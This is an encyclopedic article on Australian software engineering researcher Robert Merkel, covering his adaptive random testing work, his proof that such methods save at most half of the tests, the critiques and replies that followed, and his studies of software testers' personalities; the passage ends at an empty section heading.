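# Robert Merkel: software testing research and public commentary

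## Career and the testing problem he worked on

Robert Merkel is an Australian software engineering researcher who studies software testing, especially how to choose test inputs when there is no time to try them all. He received his doctorate from Swinburne University of Technology in Melbourne in 2005, worked there as a researcher for some years, and then became a lecturer in software engineering at Monash University, also in Melbourne. Much of his research concerns adaptive random testing (ART), which picks test inputs at random but keeps each new one away from those already run. He has also studied professional software testers and written about software failures for general readers, for instance in *How the Heartbleed bug reveals a flaw in online security* (2014).

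### From Swinburne to Monash

Merkel was publishing by 2003, two years before he finished his doctorate. His supervisor was Tsong Yueh Chen, a software testing researcher at Swinburne and the lead author of the paper that introduced the first ART method. They kept working together after the thesis and published their most recent joint paper in 2021.

The thesis, *Analysis and enhancements of adaptive random testing*, is dated 2005, but Swinburne only posted it in its online repository in July 2024. In it Merkel asked how far any method of this kind can improve on plain random testing, how to reduce the computation adaptive random testing needs, and how to use it on programs with non-numeric inputs.

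For the years that followed, the affiliations on his papers are the best guide to where he worked. Chen, Kuo and colleagues' *Adaptive Random Testing* (2009), a survey of the field that he co-wrote, lists him in Swinburne's Faculty of Information and Communication Technologies. Mei, Chan and colleagues' *XML-Manipulating Test Case Prioritization for XML-Manipulating Services* (2011) still gives him a Swinburne address, at the Centre for Software Analysis and Testing, but the article had a technical report number from 2010, so the address may be a little older than the journal issue. By September 2011 he was at Monash, the affiliation he gave at a conference in Banff, Canada, for Kanij, Merkel and Grundy's *A preliminary study on factors affecting software testing team performance*. He therefore moved between 2010 and September 2011.

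After the move, Merkel kept working with his old colleagues. Tanjila Kanij and John Grundy, his co-authors on the Banff paper, were both at Swinburne, as were Nath and Merkel's two other co-authors on *Towards a better understanding of testing if conditionals* (2012).

His papers then list Monash addresses for seven years. The university's research portal also lists Kanij, Merkel and Grundy's *A preliminary survey of factors affecting software testers* (2014) and gives his full name as Robert Graham Merkel. Author biographies on The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, and on Fair Observer, in *Robert Merkel*, call him a lecturer in software engineering at Monash. According to the Fair Observer biography, SWEBOK, the IEEE's guide to generally accepted knowledge in software engineering, cites his work on ART.

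Neither biography is dated, so it is unclear whether he is still at Monash. The latest dated document that places him there is a December 2018 preprint that he wrote alone, *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*. In April 2020 Gizmodo Australia credited an analysis of COVIDSafe, the Australian government's contact-tracing app, to four authors, including a Robert Merkel, whom it identified only by name.

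### The publication record

The computer science bibliography dblp listed 39 items under his name in March 2025: 11 journal articles, 24 conference papers, three preprints and the proceedings of a workshop on random testing that he edited with Johannes Mayer in 2006. One of the preprints is an early version of a conference paper. Sorted by title, the 35 journal and conference papers fall into these groups:

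| Subject | Papers | Years | Main co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random and adaptive random testing | 15 | 2003–2016 | Chen, Kuo |
| Software testers and their work | 8 | 2011–2015 | Kanij, Grundy |
| Testing of web services | 4 | 2009–2015 | Mei, Chan, Tse; Cooray, Hamlyn-Harris |
| Kinds of programming fault | 3 | 2012–2014 | Nath, Lau |
| Checking of optimisation programs | 2 | 2008–2011 | Chen, Lin, Wang |
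| Metamorphic testing | 2 | 2009–2011 | Chen, Kuo, Tam |
| Covering arrays | 1 | 2021 | Huang, Chen |

Metamorphic testing is for programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. The tester runs the program on related inputs and checks that the outputs have the expected relationship to one another. A covering array is a compact set of tests that includes every combination of values for any small group of a program's settings.

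Chen co-wrote 19 of the 35 papers, including all 11 that appeared up to 2008. From 2009 Merkel published with a wider range of co-authors, and after he moved to Monash he wrote most of his papers with Kanij and Grundy or with Shimul Nath and Man Fai Lau. Two preprints have no counterpart among the journal and conference papers: the 2018 study of self-driving cars, and Merkel and Georgeson's *Cloud-Based Distributed Mutation Analysis* (2016), on a technique that plants small faults in a program to find out whether its tests detect them.

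Citation counts for this work are less certain. Two 2026 versions of a profile on the statistics site Rankless, both based on the open database OpenAlex, differ widely. Rankless' *Robert Merkel* lists 41 papers with about 1,100 indexed citations and an h-index of 18, meaning that 18 of the papers have at least 18 citations each. The other version lists 35 papers with 683 citations. It also includes the journal *Violence Against Women* among the places he has published, which looks like a confusion with another Robert Merkel, and the site warns that its data can mix up authors. Neither citation total is very reliable, and the dblp list is the safer guide to what he wrote.

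### Testing on a sample of the inputs

Most of the papers deal with the problem that even very small programs can have too many possible inputs to test them all. A program that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 18 billion billion, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Testers call the set of all inputs a program can take its input domain, and in practice they can only test a sample of it.

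Testing a sample of inputs can reveal faults, but as Nath and colleagues point out, no method short of exhaustive testing can guarantee that a program has none. A fault here is a defect in the code that causes failures, which are occasions when the program does not do what its specification requires. Programmers repair the faults behind the failures that testers observe, and a single fault can cause failures on a great many inputs.

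The failure rate, written θ, is the share of the input domain that makes the program fail. In *A Cost-Effective Random Testing Method for Programs with Non-Numeric Inputs* (2016), Barus, Chen and colleagues define it as the probability that an input causes a failure. The two definitions give the same number when every input is equally likely to be chosen. A failure region is a connected area of the input domain in which every input makes the program fail. A program may have one or several failure regions, and their shapes can differ between programs with the same failure rate.

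The simplest way to draw the sample is random testing, in which the tester chooses inputs at random, without regard to the tests already run. The idea goes back at least to the early 1960s. Chen and colleagues say that random testing is often easy to set up and can try things that a person would not think of. They add that testers who lack the program's specification or its source code may have no other workable option. The standing objection is that it wastes effort because it uses nothing the tester knows about the program.

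To compare random testing with its rivals, researchers need a measure of how quickly a method finds something wrong. Merkel and Chen mostly use the F-measure, the expected number of tests needed to find the first failure; lower is better. For random testing it depends on the failure rate alone. Every method has to run one test. With probability θ that test fails and the search is over, and with probability 1 − θ the tester is back at the start, since random testing carries nothing over from one test to the next. So

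F = 1 + (1 − θ)F, which gives F = 1/θ.

A program that fails on 1 input in 100 needs 100 random tests on average to show its first failure. Half of all test runs find a failure by the 69th test, but more than a third find none in the first 100.

### Finding faults and measuring reliability

The F-measure suits testers who want to find faults so that somebody can repair them, which Merkel calls debug testing in his thesis. Random testing is also used to estimate how reliable a program is. Merkel notes that it is popular for this purpose, but that some authorities have opposed its use for debugging.

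Estimating reliability and finding faults call for different samples of test inputs. In the IEEE definition that Merkel adopts in his 2018 preprint, reliability is the probability that software will not cause a system to fail over a given time and under given conditions. Because reliability depends on those conditions, a tester estimating it for everyday use has to draw each input about as often as real users would supply it, a distribution called the operational profile. Researchers studying random testing as a way of finding faults have usually assumed instead that every input is equally likely.

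The choice of how to draw test inputs can greatly change the measured failure rate. Suppose a program fails on 1 in 100 of its possible inputs, but customers enter one of those failing inputs only once in a million uses. If the tester draws from all inputs equally, the first failure turns up after 100 tests on average, which is useful for finding faults. But the resulting failure rate of 1 in 100 is ten thousand times higher than the rate customers will experience. Tests drawn from the operational profile would give the right estimate, but the tester would need a million tests on average to see one failure.

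Demonstrating high reliability also takes many tests. A tester who wants 95% confidence that a program fails on fewer than 1 input in 100 must run about 300 random tests without a failure, and a target ten times stricter requires about ten times as many. Merkel's 2018 preprint cites a calculation by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is below that of ordinary vehicles. The software would have to stay the same throughout, because the estimate applies only to the version tested. Debug testing doesn't have this constraint, because its purpose is to change the program. The tester may also favour inputs that seem more likely to fail, even if they are unrepresentative.

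### Failing inputs often cluster

To favour the likelier inputs, a tester needs some idea of where failures lie, and the way programs go wrong offers a clue. Many faults are in the conditions that determine what a program does next. Nath and colleagues give the example of a programmer correcting the condition "x > 4" to "x > 4 and y < 3". Before the correction, the program takes the wrong path whenever x is above 4 and y is 3 or more, and those inputs fill one solid block on a plot of x against y. In another of their examples, the programmer wrote "index > 0" instead of "index ≥ 0", so the program goes wrong only when the index is exactly zero, and the failing inputs form a thin line.

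Chen and colleagues gather the evidence that this pattern is common. In 1980 Lee White and Edward Cohen analysed faulty decision points in numerical programs and showed that they would often produce connected regions of failing inputs. Paul Ammann and John Knight found such regions in 1988 when they mapped the failures of a small sample of numerical programs. In a more comprehensive study in 1993, Peter Bishop examined control functions for nuclear reactors and found that virtually every fault was what he called a "blob", with its failures in one connected area. Three years later F. T. Chan and colleagues sorted the patterns into compact blocks, elongated strips and scattered points, and argued that blocks and strips were much more common than points.

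The studies used different methods and their results agree well, but all of them examined numerical programs, where it is obvious what it means for two inputs to be close together. The evidence does not apply to programs that read text or customer orders until someone defines a sensible measure of distance between those inputs.

Plain random testing gains nothing from the clustering. Its F-measure is 1/θ whether the failing inputs form one block or are scattered over the whole domain, so the program that fails on 1 input in 100 still needs 100 tests on average. But if failing inputs cluster, the inputs that work must also lie in connected areas, so a passing test is evidence that nearby inputs work too. A tester whose tests have all passed therefore has reason to choose the next input far from all of them. Merkel took up this reasoning in his doctoral work.

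## Adaptive random testing and the limit on its gains

Merkel did not originate adaptive random testing (ART). Chen, H. Leung and I. K. Mak gave the first full account of it in a 2004 conference paper, but *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to a 2001 article by Chen, T. H. Tse and Y. T. Yu. Huang and colleagues collected 140 ART papers for the years up to 2017, and only three researchers are credited on more of them than Merkel.

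### How FSCS-ART works

Chen, Leung and Mak start from a program that takes two numbers, x and y, each between 0 and 10. The programmer has written "x + y > 3" where the correct condition is "x + y > 4", so the program fails on a thin diagonal strip that covers 3.5% of the input domain. Suppose a tester tries (2.2, 2.2) and it passes. Random testing might pick (2.1, 2.1) next, which is so close to the first test that it will probably pass too, as in fact it does. The three researchers proposed drawing several random inputs each time and running only the one farthest from everything already run. They called this the fixed-size-candidate-set version of ART, or FSCS-ART:

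1. Run one test chosen at random.
2. If it passes, draw k new inputs at random as candidates.
3. For each candidate, find the distance to the nearest test already run.
4. Run the candidate with the largest such distance and discard the others.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when a test fails or time runs out.

Take a program whose input is a single number between 0 and 1. Tests at 0.20 and 0.70 have passed, and the tester draws three candidates:

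| Candidate | Distance to 0.20 | Distance to 0.70 | Distance to nearest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The tester runs 0.45. Only the distance to the nearest earlier test counts. If the tester added up the distances to both earlier tests, they would choose 0.90, even though it is closer than 0.45 to a test that has already passed. The choice also remains partly random. The point farthest from any earlier test is the end of the interval, 1.00, at a distance of 0.30, but it was not among the candidates.

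When the input is two or more numbers, the tester measures straight-line distance. A larger k brings each chosen test closer to the emptiest spot, but it also takes more computing because every candidate must be compared with every earlier test. Chen, Leung and Mak tried values from 2 to 100, saw little improvement beyond 10, and used 10 in their experiment.

The same paper introduced the F-measure, on the grounds that testers normally stop at the first failure. By that measure, FSCS-ART did better than random testing on all 12 numerical programs in the study, each with 30 to 200 statements and planted faults. It saved 34% to 52% of the tests on nine programs and 11% on another. On the remaining two it saved less than 2%, too little to distinguish from chance. The programs failed on 3 to 18 of every 10,000 inputs. Andrea Arcuri and Lionel Briand later objected, in *Adaptive Random Testing: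 An Illusion of Effectiveness?* (2011), that failure rates in ART studies were unreasonably high.

ART relies on failing inputs being clustered, so its results can be expected to vary. If failures are scattered across the input domain, spreading out the tests gains nothing. According to Huang and colleagues, ART does best when the failure rate is low, the program has few input parameters and the failing inputs form a few compact regions.

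### Why the saving stops at half

Researchers soon tried other ways of spreading tests. Some rejected any random input that fell inside an exclusion zone around an earlier test, while others divided the input domain into parts and distributed the tests among them. Chen and colleagues report in their survey that these methods all performed within a similar range, with savings of around 50% at best. They wondered whether researchers had simply lacked the imagination to find something better.

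Merkel had found in his thesis that no such method can save more than 50%. He and Chen published the proof in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (2008).

The proof concerns an imaginary tester who knows more than any real one. As Chen and colleagues describe it, this tester knows that the program has a single failure region, and knows its size, shape and orientation, but not its location. The tester treats every possible location as equally likely. They justify this with Laplace's principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal weight when there is no reason to favour any of them. A tester using FSCS-ART also has no information about location, and knows only that failing inputs tend to cluster. So if the imaginary tester cannot save more than half the tests, neither can the real one.

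If the failure region covers 1% of the input domain, the best plan is to run a regular grid of about 100 tests, in any order, spaced so that the region must contain one of them wherever it lies. The test that fails is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence, so reaching it takes an average of (1 + 100)/2, or 50.5 tests, compared with 100 for random testing. Similarly, finding a prize hidden in one of 100 boxes takes an average of 50.5 tries for someone who never opens the same box twice, and 100 for someone who picks a box at random each time, with repeats allowed.

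A short argument shows that no other plan can beat the grid. If every input is equally likely to lie in the failure region, each test has a chance θ of failing, so the first n tests have at most a chance nθ of including a failure. The chance that all n pass is therefore at least 1 − nθ. Reacting to the results along the way doesn't help, because until the first failure every result is a pass. Since the tester runs test n + 1 only if the first n have passed, adding up these chances gives the expected number of tests. When 1/θ is a whole number,

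F ≥ 1 + (1 − θ) + (1 − 2θ) + … + θ = (1/θ + 1)/2.

For random testing F is 1/θ, so the bound means that a tester who has no information about where the failures are can cut the average number of tests by half at most. If θ is 0.001, that means 500.5 tests instead of 1,000. Chen and Merkel proved the same limit for programs whose failing inputs form several regions.

The arithmetic assumes the failure region is small compared with the input domain. If the region has to fit entirely inside the domain, inputs near the edge are less likely to fail than inputs in the middle, and the tester can take advantage of that. For a square region covering 1% of a square domain, a 9-by-9 grid of 81 tests is enough to hit the region, and the average number of tests needed falls to 41. This edge effect fades as the region shrinks. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the average is 4,901 tests, or 49% of the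 10,000 that random testing needs.

Chen and Merkel also looked for limits on two older measures of effectiveness. The P-measure is the probability that a set of tests finds at least one failure. By the argument above, it is at most nθ. With θ at 0.01, 50 tests have at most a 50% chance of finding a failure, compared with 39.5% for random testing. The E-measure is the expected number of failures that a set of tests finds. For tests fixed in advance, it is nθ however the tester spreads them, because each test has the same chance of failing.

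### What would get past the limit

The limit applies only to a tester who knows nothing about where the failures are. Chen and colleagues conclude that any further reduction in the number of tests has to come from information about the failures' location, and that researchers without it would do better to make ART run more efficiently. They give the example that failures often lie at or near boundaries, where a program switches from one kind of processing to another. Writing "index > 0" instead of "index ≥ 0" creates such a fault, and a tester who routinely tries boundary values would find it almost at once.

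Even an uncertain hint about where the failure region lies can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If a tester thinks there is an 80% chance that the region lies in one fifth of the input domain, and θ is 0.01, the tester can cover that fifth with 20 tests and run the other 80 only if those all pass. The first failure takes 10.5 tests on average if the hint is right and 60.5 if it is wrong. The overall average is 20.5 tests, compared with 50.5 for the best possible method without the hint. This saving depends on the 80% estimate being accurate, and there would be none if the region were equally likely to be anywhere.

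This also limits how well the theorem applies to real software. The assumption of equal likelihood reflects the tester's ignorance, but programmers don't spread their mistakes evenly over the input domain. Anyone who knows which parts of a program are new or complicated has some information that the theorem's imaginary tester lacks.

### How many runs a comparison needs

One of the 2004 results, a saving of 52% on a program called EL2, is above the limit. Chen, Leung and Mak measured averages of 686 tests for FSCS-ART and 1,431 for random testing. This doesn't contradict the limit, which is an average over all the places where the failure region could be. A single program may have its failures where FSCS-ART happens to test early. Chance could also explain the result. After 3,000 runs of each method, each average still had a margin of error of nearly 4%, so the true saving could be slightly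 under 50%.

Merkel explained in his thesis why these averages are so hard to pin down. Under random testing, the number of tests to the first failure follows a geometric distribution, which also describes how many rolls of a die it takes to get a six. For the first failure to come at test n, the first n − 1 tests must pass and the next must fail, which has a probability of

(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻¹ θ.

The mean of this distribution is 1/θ and its standard deviation is √(1 − θ)/θ. When θ is small, the two are almost equal. For a program that fails on 1 input in 100, the mean is 100 tests and the standard deviation is 99.5. About one run in 20 finds a failure within five tests, and about one in 20 takes 299 or more.

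The result holds for random testing with replacement, in which the tester may draw the same input twice. ART has no such simple formula, so Chen, Kuo and Merkel (2004), in *On the statistical properties of the F-measure*, simulated two ART methods to see how their results were distributed. In the worst case, the distribution was very similar to that of random testing. ART therefore sometimes has no advantage, contrary to a conjecture that it is always more effective than random testing. Chen, Kuo and Merkel returned to the statistics in a journal article, *On the statistical properties of testing effectiveness measures* (2006).

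The geometric distribution makes it possible to work out how many runs an experiment needs. Each run starts afresh and ends at the first failure, and the experimenter averages the counts. To estimate a mean μ to within 5% at 95% confidence, with a standard deviation σ, the number of runs has to be at least

(1.96σ / 0.05μ)² = (1.96 × 99.5 / 5)² ≈ 1,521.

The figure 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which closely approximates the distribution of averages over many runs. When failures are rare, σ is nearly equal to μ, so the formula gives about 1,500 runs for almost any program under random testing. Chen, Leung and Mak had used the same formula with the standard deviations they measured, and got between 1,438 and 1,650 runs for their 12 programs. Each run gets longer as the failure rate falls. At 1 failing input in 100, the 1,500 runs take about 150,000 tests, and at 1 in 1,000 they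 take about 1.5 million.

With only 100 runs, the margin of error is about 20%, so a method whose true average is 100 tests could easily come out at 85 or 115. A comparison between two methods is affected by the errors in both averages. On the program GAMMQ, FSCS-ART averaged 1,081 tests and random testing averaged 1,220, a saving of 139 tests, or 11%. The 3,000 runs of each method were enough to establish that difference. With 100 runs of each, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 315 tests, more than twice the difference, and random testing could easily have come out ahead.

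A halving is large enough to show up in 100 runs, so small experiments can still detect ART's biggest gains. They are much less useful for ranking two ART methods that differ by a few per cent. If both methods' results vary about as much as those of random testing, it takes about 3,000 runs of each just to reduce the margin of error on the difference to 5%.

Many experimenters used far fewer runs. Huang and colleagues found that about 46% of the papers with experiments on real programs reported 100 runs or fewer, and only 13% used the formula to calculate the number. Simulations are easier to repeat, and 86% of the papers with simulations either used the formula or reported at least 1,000 runs.

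## Experiments on programs and studies of testers

FSCS-ART can save up to half the tests, but choosing them takes computing time. The tester has to compare each of the k candidates for the next test with every test already run, so choosing n tests takes

k(1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)) = k·n(n − 1)/2

distance calculations. With 10 candidates, that comes to 49,500 calculations for 100 tests and about 500 million for 10,000. The cost is therefore worst for rare failures, which take the most tests to find.

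### Cheaper ways to spread tests

In his thesis, Merkel proposed and evaluated several ways to reduce this overhead. Some gain speed by allowing a less even spread or less randomness.

Two of the methods divide the input domain into parts as testing goes on and spread the tests among those parts. In a simple scheme of this kind, if inputs range from 0 to 1 and the first test is 0.20, the tester draws the next test at random from the empty upper half. Once both halves contain a test, the tester divides the range into quarters and places a test in each empty quarter. This requires no distance calculations, but two tests can still land close together on either side of a boundary, for example at 0.49 and 0.51.

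Another method uses quasi-random sequences, which fill a space evenly. One of the simplest begins 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8. Each number depends only on its place in the sequence, so the ten-thousandth test takes hardly more work than the first. But the sequence is the same every time unless the tester adds some randomness, a problem that Liu and Chen later worked on.

Merkel also proposed a faster way to run FSCS-ART, using a Voronoi diagram. The diagram gives each earlier test a cell containing all the points closer to that test than to any other. To find the earlier test nearest to a candidate, the tester only has to find which cell the candidate is in.

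These methods are for numeric inputs. For programs with other kinds of input, Merkel suggested measuring the distance between inputs with categories from an existing technique, category-partition testing. He and five colleagues published a large experiment on this idea in 2016, five years after two critics had argued that ART was hardly worth using.

### Arcuri and Briand's critique

Arcuri and Briand ran what they called the largest empirical analysis of ART in the literature. It used nearly ten trillion test cases and 3,727 mutants (copies of a program with a small planted fault) made from 11 programs.

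Their best-known result concerns a short program that takes the lengths of three sides and classifies the triangle they form. *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams* (Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella, 2024) reports that, on a mutant that failed on about 1.5 inputs in 100,000, random testing and ART needed similar numbers of tests, with no statistically significant difference. Random testing found the fault in 10.3 milliseconds on average, while ART took 47.7 minutes, about 280,000 times as long.

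ART could still be worthwhile if each test were slow to run, so Arcuri and Briand calculated how slow it would have to be. They assumed that ART halves the number of tests, which is as much as Chen and Merkel's limit allows on average. ART then runs N = 1/(2θ) tests and saves another N. It comes out ahead only if running the N saved tests would take longer than the k·N(N − 1)/2 distance calculations, so a single test must take longer than

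k(N − 1)/2

of those calculations. With 10 candidates and a failure rate of 1 in 100, that is 245 calculations. For the triangle mutant it is about 165,000, which Arcuri and Briand considered highly unlikely in practice. How unlikely it is depends on the distance measure. If one distance takes a microsecond to calculate, a test has to take 0.165 seconds, which is not unusual for a large system. If it takes a millisecond, as it can when the inputs are long sequences, a test has to take nearly three minutes.

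They also considered a tester who can run only 15 to 50 tests. ART was more likely than random testing to find a failure, but the chance was low with either method. ART can't do much better than random testing here because, when failures are rare, random testing already comes very close to Chen and Merkel's upper limit of nθ for n tests. With 50 tests on a program like the triangle mutant, random testing's chance of finding a failure and the upper limit are both about 1 in 1,300.

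Arcuri and Briand concluded that ART is of little use in most situations "unless drastic enhancements are developed". They thought earlier studies had judged ART more favourably because they used few programs, planted faults unsystematically, chose faults that were too easy to trigger and mostly counted tests instead of measuring time. Few of the studies had an automatic way to check whether an output was correct. Checking by hand would make each test slow enough to favour ART, but even if ART halved the number of tests, a person would have to check about 33,000 outputs to find the triangle fault.

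### The replies

Bertrand Meyer replied on 11 July 2011, before Arcuri and Briand presented the paper. His group at ETH Zurich had extended ART to object-oriented programs, measuring the distance between two objects by their types, their values and the other objects they refer to. Arcuri and Briand had pointed out that this version took 1.6 times as long as random testing to find a fault. In *Testing insights*, Meyer (2011) said that his group's paper had reported the delay prominently, but he agreed that total time matters more than the number of tests.

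Meyer objected mainly to the planted faults. He argued that mutation tools mostly produce slips such as a plus sign in place of a minus, whereas the important faults come from errors in a programmer's reasoning. His own group tested only delivered software with real faults. He admitted that he knew of no good studies on whether planted faults are realistic. His objection applies equally to the research in favour of ART, which has also relied on planted faults. According to Huang and colleagues, only a small proportion of ART experiments up to 2017 reported finding real faults. The objection also has no bearing on the computing time needed for the distance calculations.

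Merkel and his co-authors dealt with that cost directly. Barus and colleagues set out to choose tests for programs with non-numeric inputs in time proportional to the number of tests. The tester first lists the features of an input that affect how the program runs, called categories, and the possible choices for each. The distance between two inputs is the number of categories in which they differ. They give the example of a system that processes transactions:

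| Transaction | Unit type | Customer type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cheque | Business | Accepted |
| B | Credit | Personal | Rejected |
| C | Inventory item | Business | Accepted |

A and C differ only in unit type, so the distance between them is 1. B differs from both in all three categories, so its distance from each is 3.

Their algorithm, ARTsum, runs the candidate with the largest total distance to all earlier tests. Adding up distances is a poor rule for numeric inputs, but Barus and colleagues argue that it suits a coarse measure like this one. It also means the tester only has to keep a running count of how often each choice has come up. Suppose A and B have already run. Neither shares C's unit type, one shares its customer type and one shares its status, so C's total distance is (2 − 0) + (2 − 1) + (2 − 1) = 4. This calculation takes the same amount of work however many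 earlier tests there are.

The experiment covered 14 programs written in C, including six small Unix utilities and the part of the search tool grep that interprets search patterns. They contained 310 faults, nearly all planted. The researchers ran each method 2,000 times on every fault because the number of tests to the first failure varies widely between runs. ARTsum needed significantly fewer tests than random testing on 10 of the programs. The difference was not significant on three, and random testing was significantly better on tcas, a program for aircraft collision alarms. ARTsum needed fewer tests on average for 229 of the 310 faults, including all 20 in grep.

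ARTsum took 2 to 8 times as long as random testing to generate its tests, but generating a test was quick compared with running it. For grep, ARTsum needed about 6 microseconds to choose a test, and the program took about 300 microseconds to run it. On one grep fault, the total time to the first failure was 13 milliseconds with ARTsum and 31 with random testing.

The results on some programs were worse because an input can pass while others with the same choices fail. The passing test then steers ARTsum away from the area where the failures are. On the replace program, ART did better when the failing combinations of choices were far apart and worse when they were close together. Barus and colleagues advise testers to use more and finer categories, but this adds work before testing starts. They chose the categories themselves and acknowledge that other testers might choose less useful ones.

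The study answers the objection about computational overhead much better than the one about failure rates. For the Unix utilities, the researchers discarded every mutant that 100,000 random tests did not expose. They looked for real faults in grep's history and found only one they could use, because most of the others affected particular platforms or showed up too rarely for an experiment. This supports Arcuri and Briand's point that the faults in ART experiments cause failures more often than those in mature software. Barus and colleagues say further work is needed on very low failure rates.

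Merkel was also involved in a 2011 project that used ART to fuzz the out-of-memory killer in embedded Linux, which shuts programs down when memory runs out. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of random inputs.

### Newer algorithms

Researchers have since continued to reduce the amount of computing ART needs. In *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023) sort earlier tests into buckets so that tests close to each other usually end up together. They compare each candidate only with the tests in its own bucket, which occasionally misses the nearest test. In simulations and experiments on more than 30 real programs, the method found failures about as well as the original ART and generally took less computing, especially for programs with many input parameters. However, it is much easier to be faster than the original ART than to be faster than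 random testing.

Biagiola and colleagues did compare their method with random testing, and measured time as well as the number of tests. They treat each input as a string and count every pair of neighbouring characters in the tests so far. The next test is the candidate that would give these counts the highest entropy, meaning the most even spread across pairs. Suppose the earlier tests are "aba", "abb" and "bc". The candidate "abc" only repeats earlier pairs and gives an entropy of 1.84, while "cb" adds a new pair and gives 2.25, so "cb" runs next. Each candidate takes one calculation however many tests have run, so 100 tests with 10 candidates take 990 calculations instead of 49,500. By Arcuri and Briand's reasoning, a test now has to take only about 10 times as long as one of these calculations.

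They tried the method on a mutant of a short function that checks whether a string is a palindrome. The averages at two of the failure rates were:

| Failure rate | Method | Tests to first failure | Time | Time with a 10 ms delay per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Random testing | 100 | 0.001 s | 1.2 s |
| 1 in 100 | ART with string distances | 48 | 5.6 s | – |
| 1 in 100 | ART with character pairs | 123 | 0.14 s | 2.1 s |
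| 1 in 1,000 | Random testing | 985 | 0.10 s | 13.5 s |
| 1 in 1,000 | ART with string distances | 252 | 70 s | – |
| 1 in 1,000 | ART with character pairs | 168 | 0.46 s | 3.3 s |

When the function ran at full speed, random testing was always the fastest, even at a failure rate of 1.5 in 100,000, where the new method needed a tenth as many tests. With the delay, the new method was faster at every failure rate except 1 in 100. Some of the savings in tests are far above one half. Chen and Merkel's limit is an average, so the saving on a single fault can exceed it, but there is no reason to expect such savings for faults in general.

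Biagiola and colleagues also tested six web applications, giving each method eight hours per run. A test took about four seconds, slow enough that it should suit ART. The older form of ART still did badly, because it spent an average of 16.7 seconds choosing each test and so ran only 1,162, compared with 3,877 for random testing. The better of the two new versions chose a test in half a second and ran about as many as random testing. It covered 86% of the possible moves between pages, compared with 83% for random testing. The advantage came from the four more complicated applications, and random testing did slightly better on the two simplest. The paper also reports that the new method reached four times as many moves that no other method found, but the averages were only 1.7 and 0.4 per run. The experiment measured coverage and did not count faults.

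Arcuri and Briand's verdict therefore still holds for the original FSCS-ART on programs that run quickly. The case for ART is stronger when tests are slow and choosing them is quick, although there is still little evidence from real faults that are hard to trigger. Applications built on large language models, for example, run slowly. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025), choosing 500 test inputs from a pool of 1,000 took 67 seconds, or 47 seconds when the researchers compared each candidate with only some of the earlier choices. That is about a tenth of a second per test, which is usually less than a language model takes to answer.

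Researchers also use ART just to generate varied tests. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) uses it to build sets of 2 to 50 tests, which are small enough that the computation needed for the distances doesn't matter. In a keynote in May 2026, Chen, Merkel's former supervisor, said that ART uses only one fact about failures, that they cluster, and proposed designing tests around their shape, size and number as well.

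### What makes a good tester

In experiments like these, a computer can recognise the failures. Barus and colleagues ran every test on both the faulty program and the original, and counted any difference as a failure. Working testers rarely have a correct copy to compare with. They have to notice that an output is wrong, judge how serious the problem is and describe it clearly enough for a programmer to fix it. Simulations can't show how well people do this, or why some do it better than others.

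In an early survey by Merkel and Tanjila Kanij, professional testers said that testers differ substantially in effectiveness. They attributed this to knowledge of the field the software serves, experience, general intelligence and personal characteristics. Merkel, Kanij and John Grundy then examined personal characteristics in *An Empirical Study of the Effects of Personality on Software Testing* (2013).

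The researchers recruited 48 computing students at Swinburne and Monash, fewer than a quarter of whom had worked as testers, and paid them $25 each. The students filled in a standard personality questionnaire that measures extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. They then tested a Java program of 1,017 lines that calculates ways to link a set of towers into a network. Thirteen of the program's 20 known bugs were mistakes that other students had made when they wrote the same program for an assignment, and the researchers added the other seven.

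Kanij and colleagues scored each student on bugs found per minute, the average severity of those bugs, and the quality of the bug report on a scale from 0 to 8. The average student found a bug about every eight minutes and scored only 1.56 for the report. Two traits had statistically significant correlations with these scores:

| Trait | Bugs per minute | Average severity | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
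| Extraversion | 0.04 | −0.13 | −0.27 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.25 | −0.24 | 0.03 |

More extraverted students tended to write poorer reports. More conscientious students found bugs faster, but the bugs were less severe on average. Both effects are weak. Extraversion had a correlation of −0.27 with report quality, so it accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

These correlations could also be due to chance. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction, although they had no clear prediction for each trait and found the result for extraversion surprising. A two-tailed test on 48 people requires a correlation of about 0.28 for significance, and none of these reaches that. The researchers also compared five traits with three scores, so one significant result by chance would not be unusual.

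The severity score could also fall when a student found more bugs. A student who found a single critical bug would get the maximum of 0.4, while a student who found all 20 bugs would get 0.285, because most of them were less serious. Conscientious students may therefore have scored lower simply because they found more. The researchers also calculated an overall score by adding the three measures, but report quality had by far the largest values and almost entirely determined the total. The negative correlation they found between extraversion and overall effectiveness therefore mostly repeats the result for report quality.

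Kanij and colleagues warn that the task was much smaller than real testing work and that the results may not apply to professionals. They hoped to repeat the study with working testers. In *An empirical investigation of personality traits of software testers*, they asked whether testers differ in personality from other people who develop software. In *Beliefs, Practices, and Personalities of Software Engineers*, Smith, Bird and Zimmermann (2016) analyzed 797 responses from one large software company and found no personality differences between its developers and testers.

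The three researchers also studied how testers work and how employers judge them. In *Lessons Learned from Conducting Industry Surveys in Software Testing*, they describe a survey on what influences testers' performance, work logs that testers kept over several weeks, and a survey of testing managers about a new way to appraise staff. Simple bug counts can mislead employers, because a tester may find few bugs when the software has few. The professionals in the early survey also thought the quality of a bug report was more important than the severity of the bugs.

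## Public analyses of software failures

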